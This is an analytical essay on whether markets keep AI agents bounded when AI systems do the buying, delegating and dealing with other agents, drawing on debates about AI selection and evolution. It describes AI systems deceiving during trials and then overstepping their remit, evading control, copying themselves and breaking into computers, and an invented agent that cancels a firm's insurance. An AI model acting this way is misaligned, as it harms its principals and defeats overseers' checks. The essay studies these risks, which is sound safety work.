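# AI agents as buyers and counterparties, and what becomes of human selection of AI agents

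## How AI agents come to choose other AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input at each step. A bookkeeping agent, for instance, might open a company's bank feed, match payments to invoices, write to a supplier about a missing receipt and file the month's accounts. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Software companies sell agents much as they sell other software, and customers renew the ones that work and cancel the rest.

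The argument from human selection is a hopeful reply to an old worry in AI safety, that a very capable agent with almost any goal would have reason to gather money, computing power and influence, since these help with nearly everything. According to the argument, deployed agents are products, and people mostly want an agent that does a limited job and then stops. Developers who supply such agents take customers from developers whose agents pursue other projects, so most agents in use should eventually have limited goals. This assumes that people choose the agents. If AI agents choose instead, the argument needs a further reason to think that the agents people want are the ones that will succeed.

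In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat consumer preferences as the main force deciding which product lines flourish and which die out. They compare such a market to the breeding of domestic animals, and they doubt it would produce selfish or power-hungry systems. Their argument applies to limited goals only by inference, because an unselfish agent can still have a goal with no limit. An agent wholly devoted to its owner might never stop cutting costs if the owner told it to cut them and no amount counted as enough.

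Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that buyers pay for goal-directed systems because these work out for themselves how to reach an objective. But a system that pursues its objective by every available means will depart from what its user meant, unless the user can state their wishes exactly. The most profitable design should therefore stop well short of all-out maximising. As minor evidence, Grace adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. People also rarely plan a century ahead, which limits the demand for agents with very long-term goals. Grace concedes that buyers will probably accept more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people. Even human buyers, then, may pay for limits mainly where they themselves would be harmed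 without them.

### What counts as a limited goal

Boundedness means having goals limited in scope, resources and time, so that the agent stops when it has done the task well enough. An open-ended agent has a goal that always leaves more to gain, so it has reason to keep acting and acquiring. *Task AGI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety, distinguishes limited tasks, which an agent can accomplish with a bounded amount of effort, from goals that more effort always fulfils further. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on the same subject, treats a goal as bounded if there appears to be no series of plans, each using more effort than the last, that the agent would rate as better and better.

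"Match every March payment above $5 to an invoice" passes because once the agent has matched them all, spending more time or money adds nothing to the rating. "Keep our costs as low as possible" fails because the agent could always press another supplier for a lower price.

A goal can be narrow in subject and still set no limit on the resources used to pursue it. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. The goal of producing "the most accurate accounts possible" has the same problem. When a task does limit time and resources, Drexler argues, pursuing longer-term aims such as gathering resources wastes effort and brings no net benefit. His example is Google's translation system, which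 has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, however much intelligence that takes. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described AI systems in general as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". That description fitted the translators and image classifiers of 2018 well, but it may not fit an agent that works for days on a loosely worded request as well.

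Even a small errand can give an agent a reason to stay switched on until it has finished because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (repeated by Boudry in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026). An agent with limited goals therefore does not necessarily accept correction or shutdown.

### Three conditions for selection

A selector is whoever or whatever decides which agents to buy, use, copy or drop. Selection pressure is the systematic effect of these choices on which traits become common among deployed agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish selection pressure from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a single model step by step towards an objective. They compare training to the growth of one organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to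 the evolutionary forces that determine which organisms survive.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which a population evolves by selection: its members vary, they pass on their traits, and some do better than others because of those traits. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied these conditions to AI to argue that competition will produce selfish systems. In their reply, Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold.

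Agents differ in their underlying model, in their prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and in the tools they can reach. Two bookkeeping agents may run on the same model while one has permission to make payments and the other must ask. Boundedness can also vary between agents, because developers build some of it in. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and listed controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes. (The company has since revised the document.) If every developer imposed the same limits with the same success, buyers' choices could not affect how bounded the agents in use are.

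Inheritance is looser for software than for animals. Hendrycks requires only that each new version resemble earlier ones, as each release of the Chrome browser resembles the last, and expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones. Boudry and Friederich point out that copying between rivals mixes the lines of descent, which makes the process less like biological evolution. Such copying mostly affects how fast limits on agents spread or disappear. A rival can copy a single line of a prompt, such as an instruction to confirm any payment above $500, without copying the rest of the agent, and can delete it just as easily.

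Unequal success means that agents differ in market share and in whether they are renewed or withdrawn. Agents that sell well get more development and more imitators, and developers withdraw those that sell poorly. Hendrycks observes that a product can gain adoption by being useful or by only appearing useful. Appearing useful can be enough because selectors act on what they can see.

The three conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich make this point to show that selection by thoughtful people and selection by blind nature both qualify, yet produce very different creatures. In domestic breeding, they write, everything depends on the desires of the breeders, and people have bred some dogs to be gentle and others to fight. This point can weaken the hopeful argument as easily as support it. If an AI takes the breeder's place, selection continues, but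 the premise about what people prefer is no longer a guide to which agents will win.

### Three routes by which an AI becomes the selector

The proximate selector is the person or AI that makes the immediate choice, which may be based on what other people want. An AI can become the proximate selector of other AI agents by buying from them, assigning them work or dealing with them.

The most direct way AI agents come to choose other agents is by buying them for someone. An AI buyer is an agent that chooses products, tools or other agents for a principal, working from the principal's brief of instructions, preferences and limits. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call an agent in this position a proxy consumer. They draw on an old problem in the economics of contracts: nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency, and for much the same reason nobody can say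 in advance how they would rank everything a market might offer. The agent has to fill the gaps, and its choices can differ from what the person prefers. Developers plan for such gaps, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the world. Hadfield and Koh's chapter is theory about the coming decade and discusses goods in general, but the problem also applies when the good is an AI agent. A busy owner who wants a bookkeeping agent, for example, may forget to say how strictly it should keep to its remit.

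An AI agent can assign work to another without buying anything. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents or models. Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute anticipated orchestrators, describing AI services that select, configure and coordinate other AI services. He treated this selection as another bounded task. That is reassuring about the orchestrator itself, but even an orchestrator with perfectly limited goals can choose an agent whose goals are not limited. Orchestrators also form chains, in which each agent passes a version of the goal to the next. Hammond and colleagues note that errors in passing on the goal leave whoever delegated the work worse off. Hendrycks imagines firms going further and giving their AI systems control over other AI systems, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire employees.

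An AI can also influence which agents are selected when it is their counterparty, the other side of a negotiation or transaction, rather than their buyer or employer. Suppose a supplier's sales agent keeps turning down offers from one firm's procurement agent and accepts those from a competitor's. The first firm sees poor results and replaces its agent. A person made that decision, but the sales agent's refusals determined which product looked bad. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents everyone else has bought. One type may work best with copies of itself, while another does well by exploiting that type. They sketch a two-stage game in which people first choose their bargaining agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over the gains from trade. A principal often does better with a delegate who is less desperate to agree, so each side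 has a reason to choose a harder bargainer than it would otherwise want, and some deals that would have helped both sides may fall through. Agents may also choose whom they deal with. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could come to interact with other AI systems more than with people, because AI systems are more available, respond faster and cost less, or out of bias.

The principal's control varies considerably across these cases. Someone who uses an AI buyer can at least write its instructions. A principal may never learn which agents an orchestrator used, and has no say over a counterparty, because it works for someone else.

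### An invented example

Suppose a firm's owner tells a purchasing agent only to find a reliable bookkeeping agent at a good price, and it must choose between two. One costs $40 a job, finishes 95% of jobs on time and asks before going beyond its assigned work. The other costs $38 a job, finishes 97% on time and keeps looking for further savings after it has done the books.

The purchasing agent takes "reliable" to mean the on-time rate and "good price" to mean the dollar price, then divides the price by the rate. The agent that asks costs $42.11 per job finished on time. The agent that keeps looking costs $39.18, so the purchasing agent buys that one. It has both the lower price and the higher on-time rate, so it would rank first under any score that rewards only those two things, however they are weighted.

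The owner might have chosen the agent that asks. Suppose a late job costs the firm $50. The cheaper agent's two extra points of punctuality are then worth $1 a job, which with the $2 saved on price gives it an advantage of $3. But suppose that once in 500 jobs its search for savings leads to a $2,000 mistake, perhaps because it cancels an insurance policy that looked redundant. That comes to $4 a job, and an owner who had thought of it would pay extra for the agent that asks. If the mistake happens only once in 1,000 jobs, the cost drops to $2 a job and the purchasing agent chose well. However, it would have made the same choice in both cases, because its score did not account for limits.

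A single purchase does not influence how agents in general are built. According to Hadfield and Koh, the mistakes of AI buyers leave market prices sound if each consumer is too small to move prices and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A similar rule should hold for agents' traits, though their analysis does not cover them. If some purchasing agents overlook limits and others overrate them, the errors roughly cancel. But if thousands of firms use purchasing agents that score only price and completion, the bookkeeping agent that asks loses nearly everywhere, and its developer has reason to make the next version ask less. Such shared blind spots are plausible, since Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models.

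The remaining questions are what AI selectors reward and whether the owner's preference still counts when an agent makes the choice.

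## The view that people remain the real selectors

When a purchasing agent picks the $38 bookkeeping agent, people are still involved on both sides. The firm's owner took on the purchasing agent and can replace it, and people at the developer decided to build the bookkeeping agent and sell it. On one view, these people remain the selectors and the purchasing agent is only their tool. Boudry and Friederich supply most of the case for this view, although they wrote about selection by people, without AI buyers in mind. Extending their argument to AI buyers requires an idea from economics.

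### Why breeding differs from blind selection

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's three conditions, on which he relies, are also met by selective breeding, as when a kennel owner breeds only from the calmest dogs. They argue that his conclusion follows only for selection in the wild.

To describe how far a process departs from blind selection, they borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that a process can have to varying degrees. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether success depends on an individual's own characteristics or on luck, and whether a small change in a trait makes only a small difference to success (the smoothness of the fitness landscape). Most computer viruses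 are a marginal case, because they multiply but hardly vary.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development is far from the standard case. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of adjusting it slightly, and they have some idea in advance of what a change will do. Above all, people with foresight guide which variants arise and which survive. The choice of survivors matters more, because even if variants arose at random, the people choosing among them would determine which traits spread.

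Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich treat the decisions to develop, approve and release an AI system and its successors as its reproduction. In their example, people at OpenAI made those decisions for GPT-5, and GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and outcompeting its rivals. Dog breeders used the same kind of control to make dogs meek and obedient, killing those that attacked people or keeping them from breeding. Developers similarly have reason to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking. But Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. If an army kept only its most lethal AI systems, they would be fully domesticated and very dangerous.

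Competition might still push developers to neglect safety. In response, Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, two risky industries that became safer as they grew. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition between operators to erode safety standards. Regulators also pushed both industries toward safety. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses than a reactor and engineers understand less about how it works.

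Another difference, more important for limits on agents, is that plane crashes are widely reported and investigators usually find the cause, whereas a bookkeeping agent's next customer may never hear that it exceeded its remit.

### Many breeders and automated breeding

Boudry restated the case in *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary published in the journal PNAS in July 2026. He was responding to *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, which distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

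One objection is that nobody is in charge, since countless users, hobbyists and companies copy and modify models for their own purposes. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the commentary, that medieval crops and dog breeds had no central breeding programme either. Thousands of people made their own choices, often without much thought. Because their tastes differed, they bred dogs in many directions. Boudry expects a similar variety of selectors to make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish.

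This reassurance depends on the selectors having different tastes, which purchasing agents built on the same few models may not have.

Boudry also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system closer to the case of AI buyers. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result, without a person judging each new agent. Boudry still counts this as breeding because people chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving coding exercises. An AI buyer could likewise apply a criterion supplied by its owner. But the coding tests define what counts as a pass, whereas the owner in the example left part of the criterion to the purchasing agent.

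People may also select for harmful traits, such as skill at holding users' attention. Boudry's answer is that the harm still comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. This answer keeps people as the selectors but gives no assurance about what they will select for. They may simply want a low price. In August 2026 the programmer Willison shared a Financial Times story headlined *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Customers who switch to a cheaper tool are real selectors, but they won't necessarily favour tools with limited goals.

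### What a sale changes in a model

Boudry's later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, quotes Drexler's point that in AI development "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, before anyone buys the product. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) similarly describes machine learning as a shortcut, because the learning algorithm corrects the model first and developers don't have to wait for the market to eliminate poor technology.

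A thousand purchasing agents could therefore choose the $38 bookkeeping agent without changing any of its parameters. Their purchases would shape the next version only if the developer looked at the sales figures and decided to build it along the same lines. The developer is a company run by people, and it could refuse to follow the AI buyers' choices.

How much protection this gives depends on how developers respond to sales. A developer that wants orders from AI buyers can train its next model on whatever those buyers reward, so the buyers' preferences still reach the parameters. It can also change the agent without training, for example by deleting the prompt instruction to confirm payments.

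Heylighen goes further than Boudry by describing the systems that this selection should produce. He argues that users' demands supply the selection pressure, so people select AI systems for usefulness, and the systems tend towards sycophancy, or pleasing the user at all costs. This is an argument against expecting selfish agents. It bears on boundedness only by inference, and it may suggest that agents will be unbounded, since an owner who loves savings would be pleased by an agent that never stops looking for them.

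### Derived demand

Unlike a dog breeder, who picks the dog directly, the owner of an AI buyer picks only the buyer, which then makes the final choice. Derived demand connects the owner to that choice. This is demand that exists only because it serves someone else's demand further along the chain, as a bakery's demand for flour derives from its customers' demand for bread.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, applies the idea to AI agents. They note that people do not generally enjoy watching an agent compile a price list for gas grills, but use the agent to get a good grill or to get one with less effort. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to want the same things from an AI agent as from a human one: the ability to act on their preferences, knowledge of those preferences, and faithfulness to them.

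Owners who want faithful purchasing agents have reason to replace unfaithful ones. Suppose a purchasing agent keeps hiring bookkeeping agents that overstep their remit. Its owner gets tired of fixing the problems this causes and switches to a purchasing agent that checks whether bookkeeping agents stay within their remit. Other owners do the same, the developers of purchasing agents notice, and soon bookkeeping agents face buyers that reward staying within it. The owners' wishes have then indirectly shaped the market for bookkeeping agents, even though no owner compared two of them.

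People's wishes might even count for more when agents do the buying. Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to be harder to sway with uninformative advertising. They give the example of phone contracts, where many people choose a plan that doesn't suit their usage and companies profit from the mistake. As agents direct spending towards better value, producers have more reason to make what people want rather than what they can be talked into buying.

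The same could hold for limits on agents. A busy owner might accept a developer's claim that its agent is careful, but a purchasing agent could compare the permissions and past incidents of fifty candidates. If owners care about limits and have told their purchasing agents so, the agents might reward limits more consistently than the owners would. Shahidi and colleagues write about markets in general, so this application is an inference, but it is probably the best reason to think AI buyers would strengthen the argument from human selection.

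### When an owner can dismiss the buyer

All of this requires owners to notice when their AI buyers choose badly. Some bad choices are obvious. If the purchasing agent hires a bookkeeping agent that cannot open the bank feed, the owner will know within days. Overreach is harder to spot because it is rare and can look like good service until something goes wrong.

Suppose the firm in the earlier example needs 20 bookkeeping jobs a month, or 240 a year, and the $38 agent's search for savings leads to a $2,000 mistake in one of every 500 jobs on average. The chance that the firm gets through its first year without such a mistake is 0.998 to the power of 240, or about 62%. Most such firms would see a year of lower prices and fewer late jobs, and would have no reason to complain about the purchasing agent.

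More time would not help much. On the earlier figures, the purchase was bad if the mistake happens once in 500 jobs, but good if it happens once in 1,000. Over two years, the firm should expect an average of about one mistake at the higher rate and about half a mistake at the lower, so the owner cannot tell from the firm's own records which rate is the true one.

Even an owner who knew the true rate might do nothing. In the bad case the firm loses a net $1 a job, or $240 a year, and finding and setting up a better purchasing agent could easily cost more than that in staff time. The agent that keeps looking could therefore outsell the agent that asks, even if every owner acts sensibly.

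Pooled records would solve much of this problem. A thousand such firms would together buy 240,000 jobs a year and suffer about 480 mistakes in the bad case and 240 in the good one, a difference anyone with the combined figures could see. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about how agents perform, including benchmarks (standard tests for comparing agents), but add that consumers will rightly worry that developers will game these tests. Airline passengers also rely on pooled evidence, since hardly any of them have been in a crash. An owner's power to dismiss an AI buyer may therefore depend on someone collecting and publishing cases in which agents went too far.

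Owners may also leave out part of what they want, as Hadfield and Koh warned. Shahidi and colleagues add that an agent can misread even what a person states, and contrast selling a house with buying one. A seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, and can easily check whether an agent achieved them. A buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout. Hiring an AI agent is more like buying a house, because an owner can easily check the agent's price and speed, but not how it will behave when its instructions run out.

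An AI buyer could get around this by asking the person it buys for. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents must learn when to act alone and when to defer to the people they serve. Before it chose the $38 agent, for example, the purchasing agent could tell the owner that the other candidate costs $2 more and asks before going beyond its assigned work. The owner could then decide in a minute. But an AI buyer that asks too often no longer saves its owner the effort it was meant to save. Shahidi and colleagues treat how to balance acting alone and deferring as a problem for research.

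Some owners will notice a bad choice and still be unable to switch agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them to any market from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides for its own site, as a bowling alley provides shoes. Platform agents are convenient and can use the platform's own data and tools, but they may steer people towards what suits the platform, and people cannot easily take them elsewhere. A platform might even require customers to use its preferred agents, in which case customers could dismiss them only by leaving the platform.

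An owner also has little reason to dismiss a buyer whose purchases harm other people rather than the owner. If the bookkeeping agent saves money by wrongly withholding payments from small suppliers, the owner may be happy with the purchase.

### Whose criteria the selector applies

Where owners cannot correct their AI buyers, the view has to rest on Boudry and Friederich's original argument. They show that selection by an agent with foresight is not blind, but not that the agent's criteria are human ones, as the view requires.

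Boudry and Friederich accept that advanced AI systems might direct their own evolution according to explicit criteria. They see no reason why this would be blinder than human breeding, and they ask why a superintelligent system would submit to blind selection when it could design its own successors. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on blind selection. But it does not support the argument from human selection, because an AI's criteria might have nothing to do with what people want. Such systems would no longer be domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, since people would not control their reproduction.

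The purchasing agent in the example is a modest case of the same thing, since it chose deliberately but no person gave it the formula it used to rank the candidates.

A further worry is that an AI might work out what people select for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arises. Boudry adds in his essay on the PNAS debate that developers retrain models that appear to deceive, which should select against deception. The first answer is weaker for open-ended goals than for selfish ones, because an owner can give an AI an open-ended goal directly. An agent told to get costs as low as possible has a reason to act with restraint during a trial period if restraint gets it hired.

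### Who decides which models exist

The view looks most secure when applied to AI developers, where people decide which models to train and release. When Boudry and Friederich wrote, they could say that people fully controlled the reproduction of AI systems. Since then, AI has taken over a growing share of the work that leads up to decisions about training and release.

The most direct figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It estimates that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. By August Claude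 was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any kind of work that Anthropic measured.

The 26% is a share of research work, not of decisions about which models to release. But research involves many choices before any release, including which experiments to continue, which training data to keep and which version of a model to discard. When Claude leads such work, it may become the proximate selector for some of these choices, even though a person set the task and reviews the result.

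Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the same time in August, and it analysed more than a billion of their decisions. Its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 20,000 in total. The Wallstreetcn report points out that this rate counts only what the monitor stopped, so it doesn't measure how often the agents erred. People could not have checked a billion decisions one by one, so most of the routine supervision must be automated.

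Outside evidence also suggests that AI is speeding up the process. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

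People at Anthropic still decide whether to release a model, and a developer could use that power to keep limits on its agents even if AI buyers preferred agents without them. But the company's chief science officer does not take human control over the rest of the process for granted. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that because so much about alignment is uncertain, developers must avoid letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves without human oversight.

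## The view that selection passes from people to AI systems

Human oversight could also lapse without anyone deciding to give it up. Hendrycks describes a scenario, which he calls hypothetical and far from certain, in which companies start by using AI systems for small jobs such as writing emails, because the systems cost less than staff and make fewer mistakes. People check the output carefully at first. After months or years with nothing to correct, they drop the checks to save money, and their instructions get looser too. For example, after a year of getting good advertisements from detailed descriptions, a company finds it more efficient to just ask its AI system for a new campaign based on what worked before.

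A loose request leaves more for the system to decide, including which other AI systems to use. The owner in the bookkeeping example might approve each of the purchasing agent's first thirty recommendations, notice that they have never disagreed with one, and switch off the approval step. Those approvals show that the choices looked sensible on paper, but they are little evidence of what the chosen agents do once in 500 jobs. Even so, a rival that has already switched off its approvals works faster, and Hendrycks expects companies that resist this trend to lose to those that follow it.

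He expects people to hand over the design of later systems as well. If AI systems run the projects that develop new ones, they could make changes hundreds or thousands of times an hour. The systems least constrained by their original programmers would improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, add that AI systems would have little reason to involve people in their decisions, since that would only slow them down. They write that the population of AI systems "would eventually stop evolving on human terms".

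### Artificial and natural selection

Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks depends on a firm distinction between breeding and blind selection, which is hard to draw within Hendrycks's argument. His main example of evolution outside biology is the web browser, where people made all the choices. Users left Internet Explorer because pages broke in it, although Microsoft had made it hard to remove. Microsoft then moved to Edge, built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. Hendrycks counts this as Darwinian because it meets Lewontin's three conditions.

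He also points out that people spread things that harm them, such as ideas on social media about how their bodies should look.

On this account, human control over selection is a matter of degree. Safety measures help determine which AI systems survive, but competition can weaken those measures and leave more of the outcome to what Hendrycks calls natural forces. AI buyers would further weaken human influence without starting a new kind of process. Hendrycks allows that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could reduce competition enough to prevent this.

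I think this is the better way to describe a market, but it costs Hendrycks something.

He bases his prediction that AI systems will be selfish on life in the wild. If breeding and blind selection differ only in degree, that prediction holds only to the extent that human wishes no longer influence which systems are selected.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and set the criteria for success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes. In the abstract of their April 2026 paper, which The Living Library reprinted, they warn that selfish replication in an ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Such behaviour doesn't require high intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's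 institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

The three also doubt that breeding AI would stay safe. When control over reproduction is imperfect, selection most strongly favors whatever helps a system escape that control, much as antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them. A second problem is that developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and get around their controls. Farmers mostly selected animals for traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on people's ability to control them.

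Boudry argued in a commentary that this danger was further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry supposed. In their July answer, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, which they call "phenotypic" evaluation, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They think a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse. They also describe how breeding could lead to the ecosystem scenario. A system that can deceive people gains leverage over them, and could use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say that the behaviour could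 allow evolution to begin.

Boudry accepts that evaluation will probably be phenotypic, and replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. They did, but rare failures are a harder problem than ordinary bad temper. A bookkeeping agent that makes a serious mistake once in 500 jobs has about an 82% chance of completing a 100-job trial without one. A buyer would need a trial of about 1,500 jobs to reduce that chance to 5%. A purchasing agent could run that many simulated jobs more easily than a person could, but it would do so only if its criteria gave it a reason to, and the results would be useful only if the bookkeeping agent behaved in the simulation as it does at work.

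Boudry's answer on deception is more vulnerable to the arrival of AI buyers. He argues that in biology, a deceiver's genes become more or less common depending on whether the deception works, whereas a deployed language model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. But suppose purchasing agents reject any bookkeeping agent that oversteps its remit during a trial. An agent that stays within its remit in trials and oversteps it afterwards will win customers that a consistently overstepping agent loses. Its developer then sells more copies and reuses its design. The agent's spread would then depend on a false impression, even if the agent doesn't want anything.

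The two sides still agree on a good deal. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. He also finds some reassurance in evolution, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and arms races rarely end in permanent victory.

### Where an AI buyer falls

In the breeder scenario, people control both reproduction and the criterion for success, though they can control one without the other. A developer still decides whether to build and release the $38 bookkeeping agent, so people control reproduction, but the purchasing agent has set part of the criterion for success. The case doesn't fit the ecosystem scenario either, because the purchasing agent chose deliberately.

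An orchestrator could take over reproduction too. It could keep a library of prompts, copy those whose agents finish the most jobs, edit the copies and put them to work. People could still shut the system down, but they would no longer choose which variants get copied. According to the abstract, self-deploying agents and evolutionary search over prompts are among the developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution. Open-ended here means that new variants keep appearing, not that each agent has an open-ended goal. Such evolution might not have to rely on chance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the possibility of a language model predicting which functions it needs to survive, then finding the code for them, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

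Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators, who need measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system of agents around a model as well as the model itself. For AI buyers, one measure would be the share of purchases that a person reviewed beforehand. Another would be whether any agent can launch altered copies of another agent without a person's approval. In the near term, it seems most likely that people will review few of AI buyers' purchases but that agents will still need a person's approval to launch altered copies.

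### How consumer choice loses its hold

People could lose influence over selection even if no AI system copied itself or escaped control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people control them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human participation. AI that replaces human labour and decision-making weakens both that control and that dependence.

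Consumer choice disciplines a developer only if the developer can tell from its sales what people dislike. When business owners hire bookkeeping agents themselves, an owner who distrusts an intrusive agent hires a different one, and the developer loses the sale. If a purchasing agent does the hiring, the developer learns what purchasing agents reject. The owner's distrust then affects the sale only if the owner states it in the brief or the purchasing agent infers it.

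Human workers observe limits that nobody has to write down. A human bookkeeper looking for savings would probably ask someone before cancelling the firm's insurance policy. An owner who replaces the bookkeeper with an agent loses this caution unless the developer has built it in, and may not realise that the firm relied on it. Kulveit and colleagues add that where institutions already reward outcomes that people don't want, AI systems may pursue those outcomes more aggressively than people did.

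This conflicts with the hope, supported by Shahidi and colleagues' work, that purchasing agents would carry out people's wishes more consistently than people do. Both views could be right, but about different wishes. For example, an agent may be excellent at pursuing the low price its owner asked for but ignore the caution its owner assumed it would use.

Hammond and colleagues warn that selection can favour dispositions such as aggression and deception, for instance when agents succeed by outperforming one another. Their concern is conflict, but ranking agents against each other may also affect boundedness. A developer can stop improving a bookkeeping agent at 95% if the owner will accept any agent that finishes 95% of jobs on time. But if a purchasing agent always hires the highest scorer, no score is safely high enough, so the developer always has a reason to improve the product. The product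 itself might still have a limited goal, such as finishing the books and then stopping.

### The forecast in four premises

Taken together, these arguments suggest a forecast that deployed agents will drift towards open-ended goals as AI systems take over the choosing. It needs four premises:

1. AI systems make a large share of the choices among agents.
2. These systems give boundedness little or no weight of their own.
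3. Human preferences for boundedness weaken on the way to the choice.
4. What these systems do reward tends to go with open-endedness.

Hendrycks's account of competition gives reason to expect that AI systems will do much of the choosing, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that human preferences will have less influence. It is less certain that AI selectors are indifferent to boundedness, because a developer could train a purchasing agent to value limits even when its owner forgets to mention them.

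Suppose all three of these claims are true. Human preferences for bounded agents then have little effect on which agents succeed, but nothing has yet favoured open-ended ones. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for the evolution of traits, makes this precise. Let *z* be 1 for a bounded agent and 0 for an open-ended one, and let *w* be the number of copies in use next year for each copy in use now. If copies keep the trait of their originals, then:

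change in the share of bounded agents = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if bounded agents tend to leave more copies than open-ended ones, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if boundedness is unrelated to the number of copies. Removing the human preference removes one source of positive covariance but does not by itself make the covariance negative.

In an invented market, half the agents are bounded. When people choose, every 100 bounded agents lead to 110 the next year, and every 100 open-ended agents lead to 90. The covariance is 0.05 and the average *w* is 1, so the bounded share rises from 50% to 55% in the first year. The table shows the share after ten years if AI buyers take over some or all of the choices. "Favour open-ended agents" means that AI buyers favour these agents as strongly as people favour bounded ones, whether or not the AI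 buyers intend to.

| Who chooses | Share of bounded agents after ten years |
|---|---|
| People make every choice | 88% |
| AI buyers make 80% of choices and are indifferent | 60% |
| AI buyers make every choice and are indifferent | 50% |
| AI buyers make 80% of choices and favour open-ended agents | 23% |
| AI buyers make every choice and favour open-ended agents | 12% |

AI buyers that are indifferent between bounded and open-ended agents slow the rise of bounded agents, and stop it if they make every choice. The rise reverses only if AI buyers favour open-ended agents. If that preference is as strong as people's preference for bounded agents, AI buyers must also make more than half the choices.

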